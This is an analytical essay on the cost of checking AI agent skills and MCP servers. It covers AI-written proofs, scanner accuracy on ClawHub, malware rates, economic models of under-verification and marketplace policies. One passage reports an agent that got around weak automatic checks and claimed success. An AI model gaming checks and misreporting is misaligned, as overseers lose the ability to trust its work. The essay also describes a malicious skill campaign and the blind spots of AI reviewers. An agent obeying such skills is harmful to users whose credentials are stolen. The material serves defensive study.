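AI has since made proofs of this kind much cheaper. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) gave an example of a seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove, even after several attempts to repair the proof using the checker's error messages. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two computer scientists at MIT, had used AI agents to verify a whole kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports their proof of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system with 6,657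 lines of C and assembly code.

The project took 102 days. The two researchers planned the proof and designed its main abstractions, and the agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and many prompts only named the next function to prove. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented several cloud machines.

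If both researchers worked full time, their labour came to about 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4. At $60 an hour, which is low for experts of this kind, that labour would be worth about $70,000. With the subscriptions included, the total is $11 per line of code, about a thirtieth of seL4's figure.

The two projects proved different things, so this comparison is only approximate. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, interrupts and the machine code, while seL4's original proof covered C code on a single processor. But the seL4 team proved that every call to the kernel eventually returns, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that programs keep making progress, or that one program can't leak data to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also benefited from nearly two decades of improvements in tools. It still seems safe to conclude that the cost fell at least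 tenfold.

Re-checking also takes less effort than it used to. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6 and could time 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after a change to what the code was supposed to do.

Somebody still has to state what a proof should prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written security project in which the proof tool missed some defects, and resolving them took tests or human review of the specification. When the automatic checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

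The more serious limit is that much of an agent component is prose. An agent might well prove that Dana's script never opens a network connection. It can't offer a similar proof for the sentence that tells another agent to email each receipt to an archive address, because the effect of that sentence depends on how a language model interprets it. More than half of the skills that Li and colleagues collected from ClawHub had no executable code, so making proofs easier to produce would do almost nothing to help check them.

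### One-off and recurring costs

The prices so far are mostly *marginal costs*, the cost of checking one more component. A registry also has *fixed costs*, such as building a scanner, writing a policy and maintaining test environments, which stay about the same however many components it checks. If one engineer does all this for $200,000 a year, that adds 68 cents per check when spread over 293,000 checks, more than three times the price of the language-model review. A small marketplace that makes 1,000 checks a year would pay $200 per check for the same engineer. It would do better to use a shared scanner, such as NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which is free and open source.

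Some costs also recur. The $13,500 for a language-model review of ClawHub pays for one pass over the registry on one day. At 20 cents each, the year's 293,000 checks would cost $58,600, more than four times as much. A company that runs a marketplace can afford this, but volunteers may not be able to.

For human review, the cost of re-checks soon exceeds the cost of the first check. Dana spent $21 to make receipt-filer. Reviewing it would cost $60 at first and, at the rate given earlier of 2.37 re-checks per listing per year, $142 a year after that, or $487 over three years. Reading only the changes would reduce the cost of each re-check.

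### What makes a component expensive to check

The cost of checking a component depends heavily on the authority it requests. If a skill can only read one folder, the reviewer has to consider what happens to those files, but if it can also read email, run commands and use the network, the reviewer has to trace where each kind of data could go. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that a system that looks for authority a skill doesn't need used about 47,000 tokens per skill. Half of the input tokens were used to test whether the skill's authority was excessive. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the analysis would cost about 54 cents, nearly three times the 20 cents assumed above.

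Remote content adds work because the reviewer has to find and read things outside the folder. A skill might tell the agent to download an installer and run it. Yang and colleagues point out that the command alone is too little evidence to judge whether such a skill is malicious, so the reviewer also has to inspect the installer, and do so again when its publisher changes it. For remote servers, the only defence is to repeat the review. A weekly language-model review of the 12,004 remote-only servers in the official MCP Registry would cost about $125,000 a year at 20 cents per review, or $10.40 a year per server.

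A skill is harder to judge when its purpose is unclear, and simple automated scans help little with this. Koc and colleagues found that 77.2% of the skills ClawHub judged suspicious set off neither the malware scanner nor the static rules, and that the doubts were mostly about authority and disclosure. A skill's author can often remove such doubts with little effort. If receipt-filer does have a backup feature, Dana can add a sentence to its page that says so and names the address. When a skill's description doesn't match its behaviour, NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends rewriting the description or changing the code before release, which leaves the work to the author, who knows what the skill is meant to do.

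Frequent updates multiply these costs. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined working MCP servers that had about 18 versions each. Reviewing all 18 with a language model costs $3.60 at 20 cents each, while an hour of human review for each costs $1,080 at $60 an hour. An author who lets an agent make small improvements every day could publish 365 versions a year, which would cost $73 to review by machine and $21,900 by hand.

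## How much of the checking can scanners and AI models do?

Scanners and AI models can read every skill in a registry, and on ClawHub they already do. They are much less reliable on skills that look risky but may be harmless, so a person still has to judge those. At the end of May 2026, ClawHub listed about 25,500 such skills, enough to occupy seven reviewers for a year.

### The ClawHub Security Signals study

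The fullest public data come from Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA. They released the results of ClawHub's automated checks on 67,453 skills. Three scanners ran on about 98% of them:

- VirusTotal passes files to about seventy antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses.
- A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns.
- SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to judge a skill's instructions and the authority it requests.

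Another language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then gave each skill a final verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the publisher. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
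| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner raised a flag, and all three flagged just 468 (1.3%). Each pair of scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Koc and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences in what the scanners examine. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and poor disclosure. The 6.8% in the table exaggerates the contrast, because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all 14 of the others.

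Scanners disagree elsewhere too. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

All these figures measure agreement between automated systems, not accuracy. Koc and colleagues released no human labels, and they warn against treating the verdicts as ground truth. If SkillSpector flags receipt-filer and GPT-5.5 then calls it suspicious, both may have made the same mistake, because GPT-5.5 had seen SkillSpector's result and SkillSpector itself relies partly on a language model. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a test set for scanners, and declined to use ClawHub's verdicts as proof that a skill was malicious or harmless.

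### How many skills are malicious?

Nobody knows what share of agent skills are malicious, and the estimates here range from about 2% to about 17%. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of ClawHub by the security company Koi at the start of February 2026, reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%). In the same month, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), written for the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 among 3,984 (1.9%). *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 on ClawHub (1.9%). The highest estimate, about 17% of the skills analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks, comes from the security company Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

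| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, citing Bitdefender | Skills with malicious payloads, early 2026 | about 17% |
| Koi | Malicious skills, start of February | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi | Malicious skills, 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by a person, February | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Likely malicious skills | 49 of 2,556 (1.9%) |
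| Koc and colleagues | "Malicious" automated verdicts, end of May | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills flagged by marketplaces' own scanners, March | 6.0% (SkillsDirectory), 23.0% (Skills.sh), 46.8% (ClawHub) |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills, but they also found 534 skills (13.4%) with at least one critical issue and 1,467 (36.8%) with other problems, such as an honest author handling passwords carelessly. The headline of Snyk (2026), the company's announcement of the same research, calls the 1,467 "malicious payloads", although the text confirms only 76. ClawHub's "suspicious" label is broader still and includes skills that merely disclose too little. Even "malicious" can be used broadly. ClawHub applied it to a browser tool openly advertised as a way past websites' bot checks, though the tool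 may do exactly what the person installing it wants.

A single attacker who uploads many skills can also change the rate. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of Koi's 341 skills seemed to belong to one campaign. Without that campaign, Koi's rate would have been 0.2%, so the 11.9% mostly measures how many skills one group had uploaded by the start of February.

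The date matters because registries remove malicious skills once somebody reports them, and ClawHub gained tens of thousands of listings that spring. The 0.3% at the end of May describes what remained after months of moderation. Results also depend on which skills are sampled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues among the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, but one of their critical-level detectors flagged 10.9% of the skills on ClawHub.

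Even after people confirm that a skill is malicious, other reviewers may disagree. An earlier study had confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 157 and agreed about only 95, which lowers the rate to 0.10%. Of the other 62, they judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear.

Holzbauer and colleagues checked for false alarms by examining the code repositories that contained flagged skills. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that looked suspicious. Two researchers examined 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. This is good evidence that scanners flag far too much, but the 0.52% does not measure how many skills are malicious, because a harmful skill can sit in an ordinary-looking repository. Finding nothing in a sample of 18 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

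The malware rate in a registry that removes the malware it finds seems most likely to be below 2%. If so, most of the skills that scanners flag are either harmless or debatable.

### The queue for human reviewers

Somebody still has to review the flagged skills. One registry, ClawHub, had 25,504 suspicious skills on a single day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them once would take about 12,750 hours, or seven person-years, and would cost $765,000 at $60 an hour.

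If 37.8% of the 75,000 new skills expected to be listed in a year were suspicious, the registry would need eight full-time reviewers to check them. If the same share of all 293,000 yearly checks, including re-checks, came back suspicious, it would need 31. The real number is probably in between, because re-checks take less time.

Reviewers would spend most of this time on harmless skills. Alfred and Bob of Workloft, a small company, ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that it rated high or critical. None identified anything malicious, seven accurately described a weakness or a deliberately broad setting, and 269 (97.5%) were false positives. Many of the false positives came from documentation, test files, and passages that warn an agent about attacks. The scanner flagged nine of the ten malicious skills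 they had planted, but if used to block items automatically, it would also have rejected 41 of the 107 harmless items.

An earlier test at the same company had a similar result. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, found that almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins from the companies that make the agents. The maintainers of a library for researchers, described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), investigated 33 critical findings and confirmed none of them. A common cause of these false alarms was a skill reading its own access key to call its own service.

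All three collections came mostly from known authors, so they contained little or nothing malicious, and nearly every alarm was bound to be false. In a registry with more malware, a larger share of alarms would be correct. But false alarms cause problems in any registry. If ClawHub hid every suspicious skill until somebody had reviewed it, more than a third of its catalogue would disappear. If it showed them with a warning, users would see so many warnings that they would probably start ignoring them.

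A registry could review popular skills first. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of downloads. If suspicious verdicts were spread evenly, about 2,550 of them would fall in that tenth, and one person could review them in under nine months. But an attacker's new upload has no downloads, so the registry would review it last.

### AI reviewers compared with human labels

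A more accurate AI reviewer would shorten the queue. Xiong and Zhang measured the accuracy of ClawHub's scanners. Two reviewers with software-security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review. The language-model scanner caught 61% of those skills, VirusTotal caught 25%, and static analysis caught 22%. The reviewers would still have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The 180 skills came from a pool of 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

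Yang and colleagues got better results on a simpler question, whether a skill is malicious. They tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They checked the labels by hand for skills from real registries and relied on the dataset makers' labels for the others, because the dataset makers had created those attacks themselves.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
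|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

Adding a language model to skill-scanner raised its catch rate from 36% to 95%, with a fairly small increase in false alarms. A language-model review can cost less than a cent, so there is a strong case for running one on every upload.

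The effect on the queue depends on how many skills are malicious. Suppose ClawHub used skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, and 206 of its skills were malicious. The AI reviewer would catch about 192 of them and flag about 4,240 harmless skills, or 22 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. Checking every flagged skill would take a little over 2,200 hours, so the queue would shrink from seven person-years to about 1.2. If Koi's 11.9% were the true rate, two out of three flags would be correct, but the queue would be more than twice as long.

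The figure of 1.2 person-years is optimistic because it excludes skills that Yang and colleagues considered risky or suspicious, which make up most of ClawHub's queue. They left these skills out because the detectors don't distinguish those categories.

Other tests also report high catch rates. *SkillVetBench* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught all 78 malicious skills in its test and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones. With so few harmless skills, though, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms on ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports a system that caught 95.2% of malicious skills on average across five language models, but about a fifth of its flags were wrong. That share would be much higher in a real registry, where malicious skills are rarer than in a benchmark.

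AI reviewers can also improve through better instructions, without a new model. After studying the detectors' errors, Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions and tested it on new skills from a benchmark they had used before. With GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 per 150 harmless skills, and missed attacks from about 11 to 6 per 150. Stronger models than those in these studies are already on sale, so the results may understate what a registry could achieve today.

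### Why AI reviewers still need people

Reviewers that do well on familiar attacks can do badly on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues also tested the rewritten skill-vetter on a benchmark they hadn't used when studying the errors. It missed 32 of 154 malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 114 with Qwen3.6. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with simpler classifiers that learn from word patterns. When they tested the best one on skills from sources it had not trained on, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Ready-made scanners running without a language model were no better. Cisco's flagged 1.1% of the harmless skills but caught 2.5% of the malicious ones.

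Attackers also adapt, which a fixed benchmark can't measure. If a reviewer catches 93% of malicious skills, an attacker who submits ten has a 52% chance of getting at least one through, provided the skills differ enough that the reviewer's errors are independent. An agent can write ten skills for about $8. A registry can suspend an account after its first malicious upload and examine the publisher's other uploads, but somebody has to investigate whether several accounts belong to one attacker.

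Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 7% of attacks would together miss about 0.5% if their errors were independent, but close to 7% if they failed on the same skills. Yang and colleagues found that in 64% to 90% of the misses by systems that used a language model, the system had noticed the harmful content but rated the problem as minor or dismissed it. They also found that two systems with different designs often dismissed threats for the same reasons. Better instructions may correct some of these errors, but a second model with similar judgement would probably repeat them.

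The same model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran four reviewing systems three times each with Qwen3.6. On one set of skills from real registries, between 16% and 64% of the skills received different verdicts in different runs, depending on the system. An honest author could therefore have a skill rejected in one run and accepted in the next with no change to the files. A registry that acts on such verdicts needs an appeal process, which takes more human time.

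Some behaviour appears only when a skill runs, and Koc and colleagues note that none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested how much a record of this behaviour would help an AI reviewer. When the reviewer saw only the skills' contents, it raised 21 false alarms. Adding the results of a static scan cut these to three, but the reviewer then caught only 35% of the malicious skills. With a record of what each skill did when it ran instead of the scan results, it caught 79%, and with both it caught 85%, raising five false alarms in each case.

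Running skills before review therefore looks like a promising way to shorten the queue, though it costs more than reading them. It works least well for skills that depend on remote content, which can change after approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetch instructions or code from outside addresses when they run.

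## Why might nobody pay for enough checking?

Even when a component's users would together gain more from a check than it costs, the check may not be worth buying for any single user, the developer, or the store that lists the component. Economists know this problem from other markets.

Suppose a store lists Dana's receipt-filer, and 1,000 people use it. A sound receipt skill is worth $10 to each of them. One in 20 such skills has a hidden fault that will cost each user $100, so the expected loss is $5 per user, or $5,000 in total. A $2,000 audit would find any such fault, and Dana would then fix it. The audit would leave the users $3,000 better off as a group. These figures are invented, and they overstate the audit's value, since real audits miss some faults.

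### Careful developers earn no premium

Suppose first that Dana charges for receipt-filer. Users who know the odds will pay up to $5 for an unaudited skill and up to $10 for one they know to be sound. If they could tell the two apart, Dana could raise her price by $5 and earn $3,000 more after paying for the audit. But a careless developer can also write "fully audited" on a skill's page. If users can't test the claim, they will pay at most $5 for any skill, and Dana will lose the $2,000 she spends on an audit.

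Economists call this a *market for lemons*, after the American slang for a bad used car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, pointed out that when buyers judge goods by the market's average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse. If enough developers stop taking care, and the share of faulty skills rises from one in 20 to one in 10, the expected loss reaches $10, users will pay nothing, and sound skills will go unsold along with faulty ones.

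Akerlof's own example also ends with no trade, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Used cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At every other price, too, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs, so nobody buys.

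*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to MCP servers and to agents that offer services through Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating work between agents. Both protocols have a standard way to describe how to call a tool, but no field for how often the tool gives a correct result or for the evidence behind that figure. A reliable tool and an unreliable one can therefore have identical descriptions. The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements.

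Agent marketplaces haven't collapsed the way Akerlof's car market does. ClawHub kept growing quickly after security companies reported in February that between 2% and 12% of its skills were malicious. One likely reason is that Akerlof's buyers know the average quality, whereas Omar, the accountant, probably doesn't know what share of skills are harmful. Users who underestimate the risk keep installing skills, so the result is losses rather than a shrinking market. Free skills also have no price to fall. But the part of the argument about developers still applies, and more strongly, because Dana can't recover the cost of an audit from a skill she gives away.

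### Each user waits for somebody else

The users could split the price of the audit and pay $2 each. Omar won't buy it alone, because he would spend $2,000 to save $5, but he would also rather not pay a $2 share. If the other 999 users pay, Dana will fix the fault for everyone, and he will save $5 without contributing. This is *free riding*, and every other user can reason the same way. Even if they were all willing to pay, somebody would have to find them and collect the money. Each user gains only $3 after paying a share, so spending three minutes per user on arrangements, at $60 an hour, would use up the gain.

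Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. If it depends on their total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. That person stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile for them, so total effort is always less than would be best for the group. The shortfall grows with the number of users. If receipt-filer had 10,000 users, the audit would be worth $50,000 to them jointly but still only $5 to Omar.

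Free riding is less of a problem for cheap checks. Omar might well pay 20 cents for a language-model review if it would save him more than that. If all 1,000 users did the same, they would spend $200 repeating the same shallow check, and together those checks wouldn't equal an audit. Varian calls this kind of case "best shot", because the result depends only on the greatest single effort. Here too, the person with the most to gain pays and the others contribute nothing.

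An agent with many components can resemble what Varian calls the "weakest link" case, in which reliability depends on the lowest level of effort. Suppose each user has 20 components, each with a one-in-20 chance of a fault, and any single fault causes the whole $100 loss. Auditing receipt-filer then helps only if the other 19 are sound, and the chance of that is about 38%. The audit saves each user $1.89 instead of $5, or $1,890 in total, so it is no longer worth $2,000 even to the whole group. This is an extreme case, because most users have fewer components and different faults can cause separate losses, but it shows that one neglected component can reduce the value of checking the others.

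### A model of cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage of checking will get worse as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They compare two costs for every task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

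Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't change the cost to verify, which depends on scarce experts who take years to train. Catalini and colleagues think the cost to verify may even rise, because beginners become experts by doing the routine work that AI is taking over.

In the model, firms automate a task if automating it costs less than a worker's wage, and verify the result if verifying it costs less than their budget for checking. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The examples come from an accounting firm like Omar's and are only illustrations.

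| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Adding up receipts, where a second program can confirm the total |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a skill that can read all the firm's email |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Persuading a supplier to refund an overcharge |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing a business partner |

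More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate. If AI learned to negotiate refunds, that task would move into the Safe Industrial Zone, because the firm can see whether the money arrives. Choosing business partners would move into the Runaway Risk Zone if AI began doing it, because a bad choice may take years to show.

A firm may still automate tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, since it gets the savings immediately while other people bear much of the harm. In the model, a firm sets its checking budget by comparing the cost of checks with the part of the expected harm it will have to pay for. If it pays for none, the budget falls to the minimum, and deploying unverified work is *privately rational*, meaning that it makes sense for the firm although it may be bad for society as a whole. The store that lists receipt-filer faces the same choice. A $2,000 audit prevents $5,000 of expected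 losses, so the store will pay for it only if it bears more than 40% of those losses through refunds, legal claims or lost business.

Catalini and colleagues present a model and don't estimate either cost from data. They only sketch the argument about over-deployment, leaving the full mathematics to a later version. The model shows how a shortage of checking could arise, but it can't be used to predict how large the shortage will be in any real marketplace.

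### Does checking have to stay human?

The most doubtful assumption is that human time will continue to limit verification. It is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes measurable, for example as an automatic test. Verification then includes only the checking that machines can't yet do, so it is more useful to ask how much of that remains, which depends on the component.

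Checking for some faults is now cheap, or much cheaper than it was. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to prove an operating system kernel correct at about a thirtieth of the earlier cost per line. Yang and colleagues tested a reviewing system that cost a tenth of a cent per skill and caught 93% of malicious skills. Better and cheaper computing lowers these costs much as it lowers the cost of writing a skill. But the same tests found far more misses on unfamiliar attacks, and ClawHub's automated review left about 25,500 skills marked suspicious, many of which need a person to judge whether the access they request is reasonable.

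Catalini and colleagues expect AI that checks AI to create false confidence, because the checker and the system it checks may have the same blind spots. They assume that the resulting penalty is large. Yang and colleagues found shared blind spots in AI reviewers, which supports this concern but doesn't establish the size of the penalty. The penalty may be smaller when the checker also sees what a skill does when it runs.

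The formula for verification also fits some kinds of checking better than others. It makes the cost proportional to the time until the outcome is known, on the grounds that the verifier remains responsible for undetected errors until then. That makes sense for someone who guarantees a component, but an hour's review of receipt-filer costs $60 whether a leak would come to light in a day or a year.

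The argument about private incentives still holds if AI does the audits instead of people. A store that bears none of its users' losses has no financial reason to pay for an audit, even if AI cuts the price of an equally good one from $2,000 to $20. The lower price would matter to a store that bears some of the losses, because the audit would be worthwhile once the store's share exceeded 0.4%, instead of 40%. That may help explain why registries are willing to run cheap automated checks on every upload.

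### Would a store pay out of self-interest?

A store can collect the money for an audit without users having to organize, because it already deals with all 1,000 of them. It can add $2 to the price or pay for the audit out of subscriptions. It also gains if people trust what it sells. Suppose it takes a 30% commission, and users who trust the audit will pay $10 instead of $5. The store then earns an extra $1,500, which doesn't quite cover the $2,000 audit, though it would with 1,334 users. The audit would be worth more to the store if one bad skill could drive customers away from everything else it lists.

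*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) identifies when this incentive is strong enough. In its model of a retail platform, the risk of harmful products lowers what buyers will pay, which reduces the platform's revenue and gives it a reason to audit sellers. If buyers can see how much the platform audits sellers and take all of the possible harm into account, the platform doesn't need to be made legally liable. If either condition fails, liability can be useful, especially when sellers can't pay damages.

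Agent marketplaces meet these conditions only partly. ClawHub shows users a scan result, but most users can't tell how thorough the scan was or how many attacks it would miss. A skill can also harm people other than the person who installs it. If receipt-filer leaks Omar's receipts, it may expose his clients, who never chose the skill and whose losses he may not consider.

A store may profit from being somewhat inaccurate. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that labels sellers good or bad and earns a fee on every sale. Labeling some bad sellers good increases sales, but if the platform does this too often, honest sellers no longer do better than cheats and trade stops. In the model's units, an honest sale gives the buyer and seller 0.85 each, while a cheating seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. If the platform labels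 90% of honest sellers correctly and charges a fee of 0.2, it can label up to 73% of cheats good before trade stops. At a fee of 0.72, the limit drops to 42%, because honest sellers have thinner margins and need more accurate labels to stay.

In this model, a platform free to set its own fee may also earn the most by paying for accurate labels and charging more, so the model doesn't imply that stores will always be lax. But a platform in the model can make many labeling errors and still keep its customers, even when they know exactly how reliable its labels are.

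How a store earns its money also affects how much checking it does. Teh's *Platform governance* shows that platforms funded by subscriptions, advertising or a fixed fee per sale tend to favour a high volume of transactions. Platforms funded by listing fees, or by percentage commissions on goods that cost little to supply, such as software, tend to favour sellers' profits instead. Either tendency can make quality control too loose or too strict. A free skill earns no commission, so a store that lists one has to benefit in another way, for example by selling subscriptions to the agent that uses it. A store that sells subscriptions has good reason to prevent a scandal, but less reason to pay to audit a skill that few of its subscribers use.

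### Large buyers

Some users have much more to lose than Omar. Suppose one of the 1,000 is a firm that would lose $60,000 from a fault in receipt-filer. Its expected loss is $3,000, so it will buy the $2,000 audit for itself. If it reports any fault to Dana and she fixes it, the other 999 users gain $5 each without paying. This is free riding with a good outcome, and Varian's analysis predicts it when one party has a much higher ratio of benefit to cost than the rest.

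Relying on a large buyer's checks works only if that buyer uses the component, shares what it learns, and runs the same version in a similar setting. Large buyers may well use the popular components, but they probably don't use most of the others. A firm that finds a fault might simply choose another skill or repair its own copy without telling anyone. It might also keep a clean result private, to avoid blame if the audit missed something. Security companies do publish what they find, as Koi and Snyk did with their studies of ClawHub, probably partly because the publicity attracts customers. But those studies don't cover later versions.

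The party that pays may not be the one that could do the work most cheaply, either. Dana knows her code and might find the fault in half the time an outside auditor would need, but she has less to gain than the firm. Varian also finds that whoever can commit first may avoid paying. Suppose the store and the firm would each rather pay $2,000 than leave receipt-filer unaudited. If the store has already declared that customers install skills at their own risk, the firm has to pay. When the amount of checking can vary, letting one party commit first may reduce it, because the party left to pay may be the one that cares less.

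### Reputation and repeat business

A developer who expects to sell to the same people again has a reason to pay for checks. Akerlof noted that a brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) similarly models companies that sell the work of AI agents and decide how carefully to verify it. In the model, the threat of losing future profits can make costly verification worthwhile.

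The audit removes a one-in-20 chance of a fault that would ruin Dana's reputation, so it is worth $2,000 to her if she expects more than $40,000 in future profit from that reputation. If she earns $5,000 a year from receipt-filer, making that much would take more than eight years, even if she has no other costs. An hour's review that found the same fault would cost $60 and be worth buying if she expected more than $1,200. Protecting their reputation can therefore justify modest checks for small developers, but expensive ones only when a lot of future income is at stake.

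Reputation gives developers a reason to check their components only if customers notice the harm, trace it to the right component, and can recognize the developer next time. These conditions often hold for established companies that publish their own MCP servers. Their customers know who they are, and a serious leak could damage a business worth far more than the server. These companies still make honest mistakes, but they have good reason to look for them.

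These conditions hold much less well for unknown publishers. If Omar's data leaks, he may not be able to tell which component was responsible. His experience with Dana also won't help him much in choosing among thousands of skills by other people. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) recreates this problem in an experiment on buying AI systems, where the market is so large that one purchase doesn't reduce a buyer's uncertainty about the next. Ratings could pool many users' experiences, but attackers can manipulate them, much as Silverfort manipulated ClawHub's download counts.

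A publisher with a bad reputation can also start again under a new identity. Mittal argues that false claims stop being profitable when maintaining them costs more than the publisher gains. But someone who steals $1 from each of 1,000 users makes $1,000, and an agent can write a replacement skill for about 80 cents. ClawHub's minimum account age makes it slightly harder to get a new identity, but an attacker can open accounts in advance.

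Users can partly protect themselves by installing only components from companies they know. But this doesn't pay for checks on components from anyone else, and it makes it harder for a careful newcomer like Dana to build the reputation that would make an audit worth buying.

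## What do agent marketplaces check today, and who bears the cost?

ClawHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all scan components automatically before listing them, at their own expense or with help from suppliers. The official MCP Registry leaves scanning to others. Most manual checking is left to whoever installs the component.

The comparison below comes from the operators' own documents, including OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* and *Plugin guidelines*. Anthropic lists plugins separately from *connectors*, its name for MCP servers that Claude can use.

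| | ClawHub | Official MCP Registry | Anthropic's directories | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before listing | Three scanners and a language model's verdict | Ownership of the server's name | Plugins: security scan, then a reviewer by default. Connectors: automatic policy scan | Developer's identity; automated scans or manual review |
| After listing | Scan of each new version; takedowns | Takedowns by hand | Plugins: scan of each new version. Connectors: no scheduled re-review | Regular comparison of a server's tools with the published ones |
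| Who pays for the checks | OpenClaw and its suppliers | Package registries and other marketplaces, if they check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What users see | Audit status, risk level and findings | Publisher's verified name | Connectors: "Verified" or "Community" label | Privacy policy and support contact |
| Responsibility | Audits are "not a guarantee" | Scanning is other people's job | No duty to monitor | OpenAI may remove any plugin without notice |

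### ClawHub before and after February 2026

ClawHub let anyone publish skills as it grew, and attackers took advantage of this. In February 2026, Koi found malicious skills there, nearly all from one campaign that disguised them as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots and YouTube tools. Underhill describes how each skill's instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't open. On a Mac, it was a command that, when pasted into the terminal, downloaded a program that steals passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.

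Criminals rent that program for $500 to $1,000 a month. If an agent wrote the campaign's 335 skills at 80 cents each, the attackers spent less than $1,300 in the first month. Having a person spend an hour reviewing each of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub would have cost $171,000. Having a language model review them all would have cost about $570.

By the end of May, according to Koc and colleagues, new skills had to go through ClawHub's scanners and receive a language model's verdict before entering the catalogue. These checks depend on three outside suppliers, VirusTotal, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and OpenClaw would have to replace any that withdrew or raised its prices.

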